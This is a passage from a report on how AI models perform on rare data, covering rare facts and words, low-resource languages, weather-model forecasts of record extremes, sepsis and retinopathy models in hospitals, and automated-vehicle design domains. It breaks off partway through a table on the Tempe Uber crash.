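In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training data. Their trend line fitted the existing models closely, but they extended it to a model over five million times larger than the largest of them. They also assumed that only size would change, but later developers changed the data and training methods too, so the estimate is a poor forecast.

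Popularity still matters for much stronger models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured popularity by the number of statements about a subject in Wikidata, a public database. GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the facts about the least popular subjects and 39% of those about the most popular, but its statements were about equally accurate for both groups (76% and 79% correct). In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5's factual accuracy in longer texts was 74–88% for popular subjects and 50–63% for rare ones. Rarity therefore seems to lead to omissions or errors depending on the model and the task.

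Different models also tend to lack the same knowledge. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on 791,060 obscure facts in Arabic and English. In each language, every model failed to show knowledge of 67% to 93% of the facts. For any two model families, 75% to 91% of the facts that at least one did not know were unknown to both. This overlap is greater than the size of the gaps alone would produce, as one would expect if the models learned from similar web data. Longer reasoning rarely helped, since a model that has never learned an isolated fact usually can't work it out.

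A rare word is different, because its context and its parts give clues to its meaning. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) tested 16 small models trained on 10 million or 100 million words. For each training set, a large language model wrote pairs of sentences with equally rare words, and the researchers swapped the words to create two wrong sentences. For example, "the cat is sleeping on the mat" became "the boat is sleeping on the mat". A model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

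Average accuracy on meaning was lower for words that occur once than for words that occur more than 512 times, by 32 points with the smaller training set and 29 with the larger. Accuracy on grammatical agreement fell less, by 13 and 8 points. Models still did better than chance on words they had seen once. The gap between the best and worst models was also wider on rare words than on common ones, up to 3.8 times as wide for meaning, so a benchmark of common words can hide large differences between models.

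The size of the training set also mattered. A word that occurred once or a few times in 100 million words was easier for the models than one that occurred equally often in 10 million. The models seem to have learned more about the surrounding language from the additional text, which made each rare example more useful.

### Whether low frequency causes the errors

Questions about rare facts may also be harder than questions about common ones. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by giving people a supporting passage for each question. People did best on questions with few relevant documents in the training data, and so did language models when given the passage. The questions about rare facts were therefore not harder to understand, though some of the answers may still have been harder to memorise.

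The same researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained another on the same corpus without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original corpus. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first model had not learned those answers either. Removing the documents cut the corpus by 30% and shortened training accordingly, which may explain a little of the fall. The experiment is good evidence that the models needed the relevant text, but it doesn't establish that accuracy on a particular fact would follow the log-linear curve if the number of relevant documents rose from 10 to 10,000.

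For images, the first evidence was only a correlation between a concept's frequency in the training data and models' performance on it, but the correlation was robust. It remained after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and it also appeared in models trained on artificial images and captions. They then collected 130,000 photographs of 290 rare concepts in a test called *Let It Wag!* All 40 CLIP models did much worse on it than on ImageNet. But the two tests contain different classes, and those in *Let It Wag!* include the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which are easy to confuse with other snakes and birds. The lower scores may reflect that difficulty as well as rarity.

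Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test by changing the frequencies. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, they trained small language models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country mentioned more often in their training text, which often works because larger countries tend to get more mentions. When the researchers chose training text that mentioned all countries about equally often, this tendency was much weaker and the models learned the task sooner. With ordinary text, the models remained more accurate when the right answer was the more common country, even late in training. The same sequence appeared in OLMo-2, an open family of models with up to 32 billion parameters. The experiment does not fully isolate frequency, because choosing different documents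 also changes the rest of the training text, but it makes a causal effect of frequency much more likely.

### What the counts miss

The counts are approximate. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of the documents they had counted as relevant, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. A search for names also misses mentions such as "she" for a person or "the city" for a place. *LMEnt* (2025), a corpus built for such studies, has about 400 million mentions of people, places and other subjects, but only 115 million are hyperlinks. Programs that link names and resolve expressions like "she" produced the rest.

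Even with a correct count of how often a person appears in the training data, researchers can't tell under which name a model learned about them. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same question with different names for the same subject. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when asked about Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. Small changes in spelling rarely altered whether an answer was right, but using initials, such as NYT for *The New York Times*, often did.

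For the models with public training data, accuracy was related to both the total mentions of the subject and the mentions under the particular name. The total was usually still related to accuracy after Nishida and colleagues controlled for mentions under that name, so a model can apply some of what it learned under one name to another. When either count was held fixed, the other's correlation with accuracy was at most about 0.2. The smooth curves in frequency studies average hundreds of questions at each point, and they predict much less reliably whether a model knows any single fact.

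Counting words has similar limits. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models of the same size trained on equal amounts of text from three web corpora. Each corpus contained at least 99.98% of the vocabulary in a school science test, yet the models' scores on it ranged from 61% to 74%. Models trained on the corpora whose word frequencies best matched the test scored highest, but the corpora also differed in quality and subject matter.

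The choice of test can also hide some of what a model has learned. *LLMpedia* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to write about a million encyclopedia articles. In a random sample of 1,000, only 57% of the subjects had Wikipedia entries. For subjects that were missing from Wikipedia but had usable evidence elsewhere on the web, that evidence supported 58% of the statements checked and contradicted under 1%. A benchmark built from Wikipedia would miss the supported statements. The other statements could not be verified, so the true error rate may be much higher than 1%.

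### Changing the frequency or supplying the text

If scarcity is part of the problem, showing a model the rare examples more often should help. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training*, tested this with a method called DynamiCS. It groups similar training images into clusters and draws from each cluster in proportion to

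(number of images in the cluster)^α

Clusters keep their original shares when α = 1 and get equal shares when α = 0. The experiments used α = 0.2, so a cluster of a million images supplies about four times as many examples as a cluster of a thousand, instead of a thousand times as many. The table compares a CLIP model trained this way with one trained on a random half of the same data. Both were trained on the same number of images.

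| Test | Random half | DynamiCS |
|---|---|---|
| *Let It Wag!* (rare concepts) | 35.5% | 46.5% |
| ImageNet | 64.5% | 69.2% |
| Bird species | 50.7% | 65.2% |
| Car models | 83.7% | 74.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 53.3% | 41.2% |

The gain on *Let It Wag!* suggests that scarcity caused at least part of the low scores on that test. Changing the clusters' shares alone produced 8.2 of the 11 points. The other 2.8 came from a second feature of the method, drawing a new sample on each pass through the data. The losses on cars and digits probably occurred because the amount of training was fixed, so more examples of some subjects meant fewer of others. With four times as much training, DynamiCS rose to 66.8% on digits, but its 80.8% on cars was still below the original baseline.

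Badhe and colleagues point out that repeating rare examples can also expose private information, because models are more likely to reproduce rare training text word for word.

A developer can also supply the missing text when someone uses the model, without changing the training data. Algayres and colleagues preceded each test sentence with one training sentence that contained the rare word. This raised average accuracy by about 5 points on the meaning of words seen fewer than eight times. But it typically lowered accuracy on common words and on grammar, so a system would need to use it selectively. In tests accompanying their trivia study, Kandpal and colleagues gave models three paragraphs from a keyword search of Wikipedia. Accuracy rose at all frequencies, and most for rare facts, even though the search was slightly worse at finding these.

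### Low-resource human languages

Low-resource languages are the main practical case of data starvation, because a shortage of text affects the answers to everything a speaker might ask. A language is low-resource if it has little usable digital text, and many such languages have millions of speakers. The tokeniser, which splits text into units for a model, makes the problem worse. Badhe and colleagues explain that tokenisers designed mainly for English break words in other languages into many fragments, which makes the meaning of those words harder to learn.

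An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results for five Claude models on a broad multiple-choice exam professionally translated into 14 languages. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score.

| Language | Weakest of the five models | Strongest of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Hindi | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| Bengali | 90.4% | 95.7% |
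| Swahili | 78.3% | 91.1% |
| Yoruba | 52.7% | 80.3% |

The models differ most in Yoruba, much as the small models in *LongTail-Swap* differed most on rare words. The current edition of the page includes Claude Fable 5.2 and uses a different version of the exam with 42 languages, so its percentages are not directly comparable. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark* ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese, as well as in German and Japanese. The strongest model in languages with plenty of training data can therefore also lead in languages where data is scarce, though ranking first doesn't show how large the remaining gap is.

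Transfer between languages probably explains much of the success in Swahili, because a model can learn chemistry from English text and answer in Swahili. Shared words also help, and *AfriNLLB* (2026), a series of translation models for African languages, covers Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish too, partly because several African languages have borrowed vocabulary from them. But transfer is incomplete even for languages with plenty of text. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, all three models tested were less accurate in Chinese than in English, though the reference material used for checking may account for some of the difference.

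Transfer seems to help a model understand a scarce language more than write it. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which tested models including the older GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, translation into African languages was harder than the other tasks. Performance rose with the amount of data available for a language. On a test of understanding, GPT-4o had middling results in Zulu and Hausa, and its results in Wolof were among the weakest. The languages also differ in grammar and spelling, so these correlations can mislead, as the project counts for rare programming languages did.

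Translated multiple-choice exams can make the gap between languages look smaller than it is, because a model that understands nothing can still get about 25% by guessing when each question has four options. Suppose a model scores 80% in English and 52.7% of that, or about 42%, in Yoruba. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, it knows about 73% of the answers in English and 23% in Yoruba. It then knows less than a third as many answers in Yoruba as in English, although its score is more than half as high.

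Translating a question also leaves its subject matter unchanged. An American exam translated into Yoruba tests whether a model can answer American questions in Yoruba, which may have little to do with what people in Ibadan want to know. Badhe and colleagues describe a study in which models were accurate on everyday life in the United States but did much worse on Ethiopian culture when asked in Amharic. Professional translations also use standard spelling and script, but many people write Indian languages in Latin letters when they send messages. Models do worse on these messages even when they seem to understand what the writer wants.

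### When the training data are secret

Researchers can't count how often a subject appears in a closed model's training data, so they have to use a substitute. Kandpal and colleagues estimated the counts for GPT-3 by scaling up those from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and warned that the estimates might be inaccurate. *Beyond Questions* used Wikidata statements for GPT-5.4. Such substitutes are reasonable for ranking subjects from obscure to famous, since the same subjects tend to be rare in different web corpora, and researchers can use them to show that a closed model does better on famous subjects.

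Counts of how often a fact appears on the public web can't show how many examples of it a model needed. If a new model knows more about obscure people than its predecessor, it may learn better from each example, or its developer may have licensed archives, up-sampled rare pages or generated many rewritten versions of them. In those cases, a fact that is rare on the public web may be common in the training data, and a correct answer about it is not evidence that the model learned from few examples. A fact that is easy to find online can also be rare in the training data if a filter removed the pages that contain it.

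The same problem makes failures harder to interpret. When Nishida and colleagues used a different name for the same subject, GPT-4o-mini was among the models whose answers changed. For the ten models with public training corpora, they could compare these changes with how often each name appeared in the corpus, but they could not do this for GPT-4o-mini.

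## Field evaluations of weather and medical models

Weather models are easier to test than closed language models, because their developers publish which years they trained on and anyone can compare a forecast with the weather that followed. Researchers can therefore pick out weather that went beyond anything in the training data. Medical models are harder to test in use, because someone must first establish which patients had the disease.

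### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Physics-based models calculate the weather from equations of atmospheric motion, while most AI weather models learn from ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which FourCastNet was trained. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They divided the land into cells about 28 kilometres wide at the equator. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, the training period of almost all the AI models. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. Because the limits were monthly, a mild January night could set a heat record.

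The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are not independent, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells for several days. The heat records made up only about 1 in 1,100 of the year's cases, so they had almost no effect on average scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested three AI models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. They compared them with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over the whole of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at nearly every lead time, and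 its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The 2018 results showed the same pattern.

The AI models also forecast too few records, and they underestimated record-breaking weather by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin over the old record. HRES had much less of this problem. Zhang and colleagues write that the AI forecasts behave as if they had a soft cap near the old record, and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Fischer told Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, that the result was a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

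### Errors that come from selecting the records

Even an ideal forecast could produce part of this pattern. Suppose today's measurements imply an average of 38 °C for Saturday, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. Training on squared error pushes a model towards the average, so the best possible model of this kind would forecast 38 °C. In the 16% of cases that break the record, the temperature averages 41 °C and the forecast is 3 °C too low. In the 2% that exceed 42 °C, the forecast is on average 4.7 °C too low. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even without any failure to extrapolate.

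If a test includes only cases that turned out to be extreme, it rewards forecasters who predict extremes too often. Statisticians call this related problem the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues checked for it by selecting cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors. This selection avoids the dilemma, but it leaves far fewer cases and excludes every record that GraphCast failed to forecast. HRES also did better in a separate comparison that counted both false alarms and missed records.

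The true temperature is also hard to establish because most cells have no weather station. Researchers instead use either ERA5 or the starting state of each HRES forecast, which ECMWF derives from the latest observations. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting states. They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for daily forecasting against the HRES starting states, and HRES was more accurate in that comparison too.

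Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid and scored all the models against the same data. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when the reference was its own starting states. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI models did better only on wind records that both they and HRES had forecast. The evidence that the AI models are weaker than HRES is therefore stronger for record winds than for record temperatures, where the result depends on the choice of reference.

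### Forecasts that give probabilities

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each produce a single forecast. Newer AI models produce an ensemble of dozens of possible forecasts, and the share that exceed a record is the forecast probability of breaking it. In the example above, a good ensemble would average 38 °C but still give a 16% chance of breaking the record.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They scored the forecasts against land temperatures from 2022 using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). A lower score is better, and both missed records and false alarms raise it. For heat records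 three days ahead, GenCast scored 21% lower than the physics-based ensemble, and WeatherNext 2 scored 24% lower.

Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. The figure was 11% to 21% for GenCast and 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction based on past errors reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%. The ensemble had missed many of the records because its forecasts were too close together and often too cool, which forecasting centres routinely correct. But the correction improved its Brier score by only 14%, so the AI ensembles still scored better on that measure.

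The results also depended on the reference data. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the HRES starting states contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Both AI ensembles had received extra training on HRES starting states, and they clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when tested against those states but had mixed results against ERA5. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where 50% to 52% of records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. The AI lead is smaller on this test, but more convincing, because neither AI model had trained directly on the station data.

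Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022. In two-day forecasts of record-breaking events, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on temperature and three beat it on wind. In ten-day forecasts of winds far beyond the old record, only one of the four still had an advantage on a score that combines the probability and size of an extreme.

For heat, the AI advantage grew as the threshold rose above the old record, which seems to contradict the idea of a cap. But only 28 cases passed the highest threshold, and some may have belonged to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so most of the AI advantage came from fewer false alarms. On those 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble. The old records also came from ERA5, which may have put the physics-based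 ensemble at a disadvantage. These results are good evidence that newer AI models give better probabilities of record heat, but weak evidence about how they handle heat far beyond the record.

A November 2026 review of 73 studies was less favourable to AI. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found that physics-based models generally remained better at forecasting records and the strength of very intense events. The review included only peer-reviewed work, which excluded the October studies of AI ensembles, and almost all the record tests it covered used AI models that produce a single forecast. The review and the October studies therefore mostly describe different generations of models.

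### Cyclone tracks and peak winds

AI models often predict where and when extreme weather will occur better than how strong it will be. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. According to Messori and colleagues, AI models were better than the physics-based models in daily use at predicting the front's timing and location three to four days ahead, but they did not reproduce the abrupt temperature drop. One suggestion is that they had learned the typical speed of such fronts, which would help them predict the timing but not what was unusual about this front.

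The same difference appears in a larger sample of tropical cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated forecasts of 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and scored it by the probability density at the storm's actual position. WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the paper) scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough usable tracks, and GenCast did so for 78%. In the earlier period, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 scored better than the ECMWF ensemble for 68% of 106 storms.

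GenCast and WeatherNext 2 both underestimated cyclones' peak winds in 2025, except at long lead times, whereas the average error of the physics-based ensemble stayed below 10%. A shortage of strong cyclones in the training data may not be the main reason, because both models trained on decades of them, unlike the FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones. ERA5 underestimates cyclones' peak winds, so even a model that reproduced it perfectly would underestimate them too. The extra training on HRES starting states, which have stronger winds, did not remove the error.

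The forecast storms were otherwise realistic. Strong winds accompanied low pressure almost as consistently as in the HRES starting states, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84 compared with −0.88. Chalumeau and colleagues selected storms already known to have become strong, so their results do not show how often the models forecast cyclones that never formed.

Rarity alone also does not explain which storm tracks AI models forecast poorly. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI model Pangu-Weather with the numerical model HRES on 104 typhoons from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather's position errors were on average 13.5% smaller than HRES's for the 83 typhoons with ordinary tracks, but 9.4% larger for the 14 that turned suddenly. For the seven that looped, the rarest type, they were 32.9%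 smaller.

Xu and colleagues think that sudden turns depend more on the structure of the storm's core, which Pangu-Weather represents poorly. Strong surrounding winds carry the storm along, and its inner structure matters less. The samples of seven and 14 storms are small, and Pangu-Weather is older than the AI ensembles, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

### The Dubai storm of April 2024

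On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports 144 mm of rain in a day at Dubai Airport, as much as the city normally gets in a year and a half. In ERA5, average rainfall over a 100 km by 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for the same area between 1979 and 2021 was 33 mm.

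Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* that GraphCast forecast peak rainfall of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. This shows that an AI model can forecast much more rain than its training data contained for that place. It does not show that AI had an advantage, because ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm fairly accurately.

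Sun and colleagues attribute this to translocation, their term for learning from similar events in other regions. The storm was an extratropical cyclone, the kind that brings much of the winter rain in Europe and North America. The training data contained many such storms between 20° and 50° north with at least as much rain. FourCastNet's skill with strong cyclones had carried over between oceans in the same way.

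The idea that GraphCast learned to forecast Dubai's storm from similar storms elsewhere remains an inference. Retraining it without those storms would have taken too much computation, so the team traced which inputs affected its rainfall forecast for Dubai. Even a forecast for the next six hours depended slightly on conditions across much of the globe. GraphCast therefore combines information from distant places, but this does not prove that it learned from the similar storms.

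GraphCast underpredicted heavy rainfall even when its training data included similar events. Sun and colleagues also examined the five wettest storms of this type between 2020 and 2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts for them peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm.

A likely reason is smoothing. If a model puts heavy rain in slightly the wrong place, squared error penalises it twice, once for the rain that did not fall and once for the rain it missed. A blurred forecast therefore has a lower expected error, especially at long lead times, when the exact location is harder to predict. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai fit this explanation. FuXi forecast a peak of about 25 mm five days ahead, which was below the local maximum in its training data, and 44 mm one day ahead, which was well above that maximum. A fixed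 cap at the maximum would have prevented the 44 mm forecast, so most of the error in the five-day forecast probably came from smoothing.

### The Epic sepsis model

Medical models can't be checked every day the way weather forecasts can be checked against the weather, so hospitals depend on external validation. The best-known case concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model regularly calculates a risk score from a patient's record and can alert staff when the score is high.

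Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan the AUC was 0.63, the sensitivity was 33%, and the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) was 12%. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* also gives these figures. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

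*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external AUCs that varied by hospital from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, equal to Epic's best figure. The model therefore did perform poorly at Michigan, but not at every hospital.

Part of the fall from Epic's figures may reflect flaws in the original tests. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, point out that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. If the score rises after the order and the patient later meets the formal criteria for sepsis, a test can count this as a successful prediction, although the staff learned nothing from it. Epic also compared the predictions with labels that were not based on clinical criteria.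 The difference between 0.83 and 0.63 therefore does not measure only the effect of moving to a new hospital.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a different type of model, built from many decision trees. It addresses the earlier criticisms of the method and lets each hospital fine-tune the model on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

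Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems between 2023 and 2025. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would flag 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to flag 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
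| Patients with sepsis among those flagged | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

These AUCs are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from three sites of its own. The original model ran silently on the same patients and did worse at every site, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The improvement could come from the new type of model, the corrected inputs and labels, or the local fine-tuning, and the study design does not show how much each contributed. All four sites had supplied earlier data for the fine-tuning, so the results show how the model performs on later patients at the same hospital, but not how it would perform at a hospital without local fine-tuning.

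The exclusions make the results better than they would be in practice. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, which removed patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that flagged 60% of the remaining cases before they met the criteria would flag only 42% of all cases.

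The study also tested whether the model identified cases before the staff did. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For cases the model flagged correctly, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. The study did not test whether earlier warnings improved patients' outcomes.

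### Why scores differ between hospitals

*Transforming sepsis management* attributes the inconsistent performance of sepsis models to differences in patients, health care practices and data quality, and adds that scores depend on how common sepsis is and how researchers define it. The results for Epic's second version illustrate some of these causes.

MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon. Sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth, so a larger share of patients there could set off false alarms. If sepsis had been as common as in Oregon, and the model's sensitivity and specificity at MetroHealth had stayed the same, about half its alerts there would have been correct instead of a fifth.

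The mix of patients can change the AUC. The median visit lasted about five hours at MetroHealth and Emory, compared with 30 hours in Oregon. Many of the short visits were probably for minor problems, which are easy to tell apart from sepsis. A model can therefore have a higher AUC in a busy emergency department without being better at difficult cases.

Recording practices affect the labels as well as the inputs. In the study, an infection counted as suspected if staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If doctors at one hospital order cultures more readily, more of their patients can meet this definition, even if the patients are equally ill. Two hospitals' scores may then differ because the label means something different at each.

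The score threshold that flagged 60% of cases also differed between the hospitals, at 14 for Michigan and 37 for Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. Even with local fine-tuning, each hospital still needed to set its own threshold.

Even at one hospital, the result depends on what the researchers count. At Michigan, 13% of the patients who were flagged at some point during their stay developed sepsis. But the model produced a new score every 15 minutes, and only 2% of the scores above the threshold preceded sepsis within four hours. The first figure is more relevant to a doctor assessing a patient, and the second to a nurse who has to respond to each alert. A vendor that reports only the first figure can lead hospitals to underestimate the workload.

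### Poor images in Thai clinics

A model can also fail to help because a clinic cannot supply the input the model needs. Google developed a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied its use in 11 Thai clinics in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade.

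The developers had made the system reject unclear images to avoid wrong diagnoses. But nurses often had to take the photographs in rooms they could not fully darken, and many images came out blurred or with dark areas. When the system rejected an image, the nurses had to refer the patient to a specialist, even if the nurses could see no sign of disease in the photograph. For some patients this meant an unnecessary journey and a day off work. Slow internet connections also caused delays.

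An accuracy figure based only on gradable images leaves out the disease in rejected images. If a model rejects 21% of images and detects 90% of disease in the rest, it detects only 71% of all disease by itself, assuming disease is equally common in both groups. Referring patients with rejected images to specialists can make up the difference, but it uses specialists' time that the system was meant to save.

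A later trial found that the model could be accurate under clinic conditions. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. It detected sight-threatening disease with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for retina specialists. The programme still referred 31.5% of the patients, some for disease and others for ungradable images or poor eyesight.

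## Accident and incident investigations of automated vehicles

When the Thai screening system rejected an unclear photograph, a nurse could send the patient to a specialist, but a moving automated car may have only seconds to respond to something unfamiliar. Developers therefore specify in advance the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself and what must happen when those conditions end. After an accident, investigators can compare that specification with the vehicle's recorded behaviour.

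### The operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the operational design domain (ODD) in its document J3016 as the conditions in which designers intend a driving system to work. The ODD can specify types of road, places, speeds, weather, times of day, and kinds of traffic that must be present or absent. According to University of York guidance, a developer must show that the vehicle drives safely within these conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A developer that cannot show this may have to narrow the domain.

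J3016 has six levels of automation, from none (0) to full (5), and the level determines who must respond when a vehicle leaves its design domain. At level 3, the system does all the driving within the domain, but a person must be ready to take over on request. SAE International (2016) explains that a system able to drive within its domain may not be able to handle every situation that takes it outside. At level 4, the system must handle those situations itself. SAE International (2018) points out that the levels describe the roles designers expect the person and the system to play, not how well they play them.

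A minimal-risk manoeuvre takes the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition". Following J3016, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes this as a condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) has criticised J3016's definition as ambiguous. The vehicle might pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane. Stopping in a lane is sometimes the best option, but it can be dangerous on a fast road.

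An operational design domain lists broad operating conditions rather than specific events. A domain of "urban roads, wet or dry, up to 45 mph" includes everything that can happen on such roads, whether or not the developer has prepared the system for it.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

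The crash happened inside the design domain. Uber allowed testing in Tempe on mapped routes, by day or night, at up to 45 mph, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The Volvo was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road, on a route that Uber's vehicles had driven about 50,000 times.

The system classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal, such as following a lane. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the previous positions. It assigned no goal to "other" objects and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and measured their movement.

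| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the Volvo's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the Volvo's |
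| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's path |

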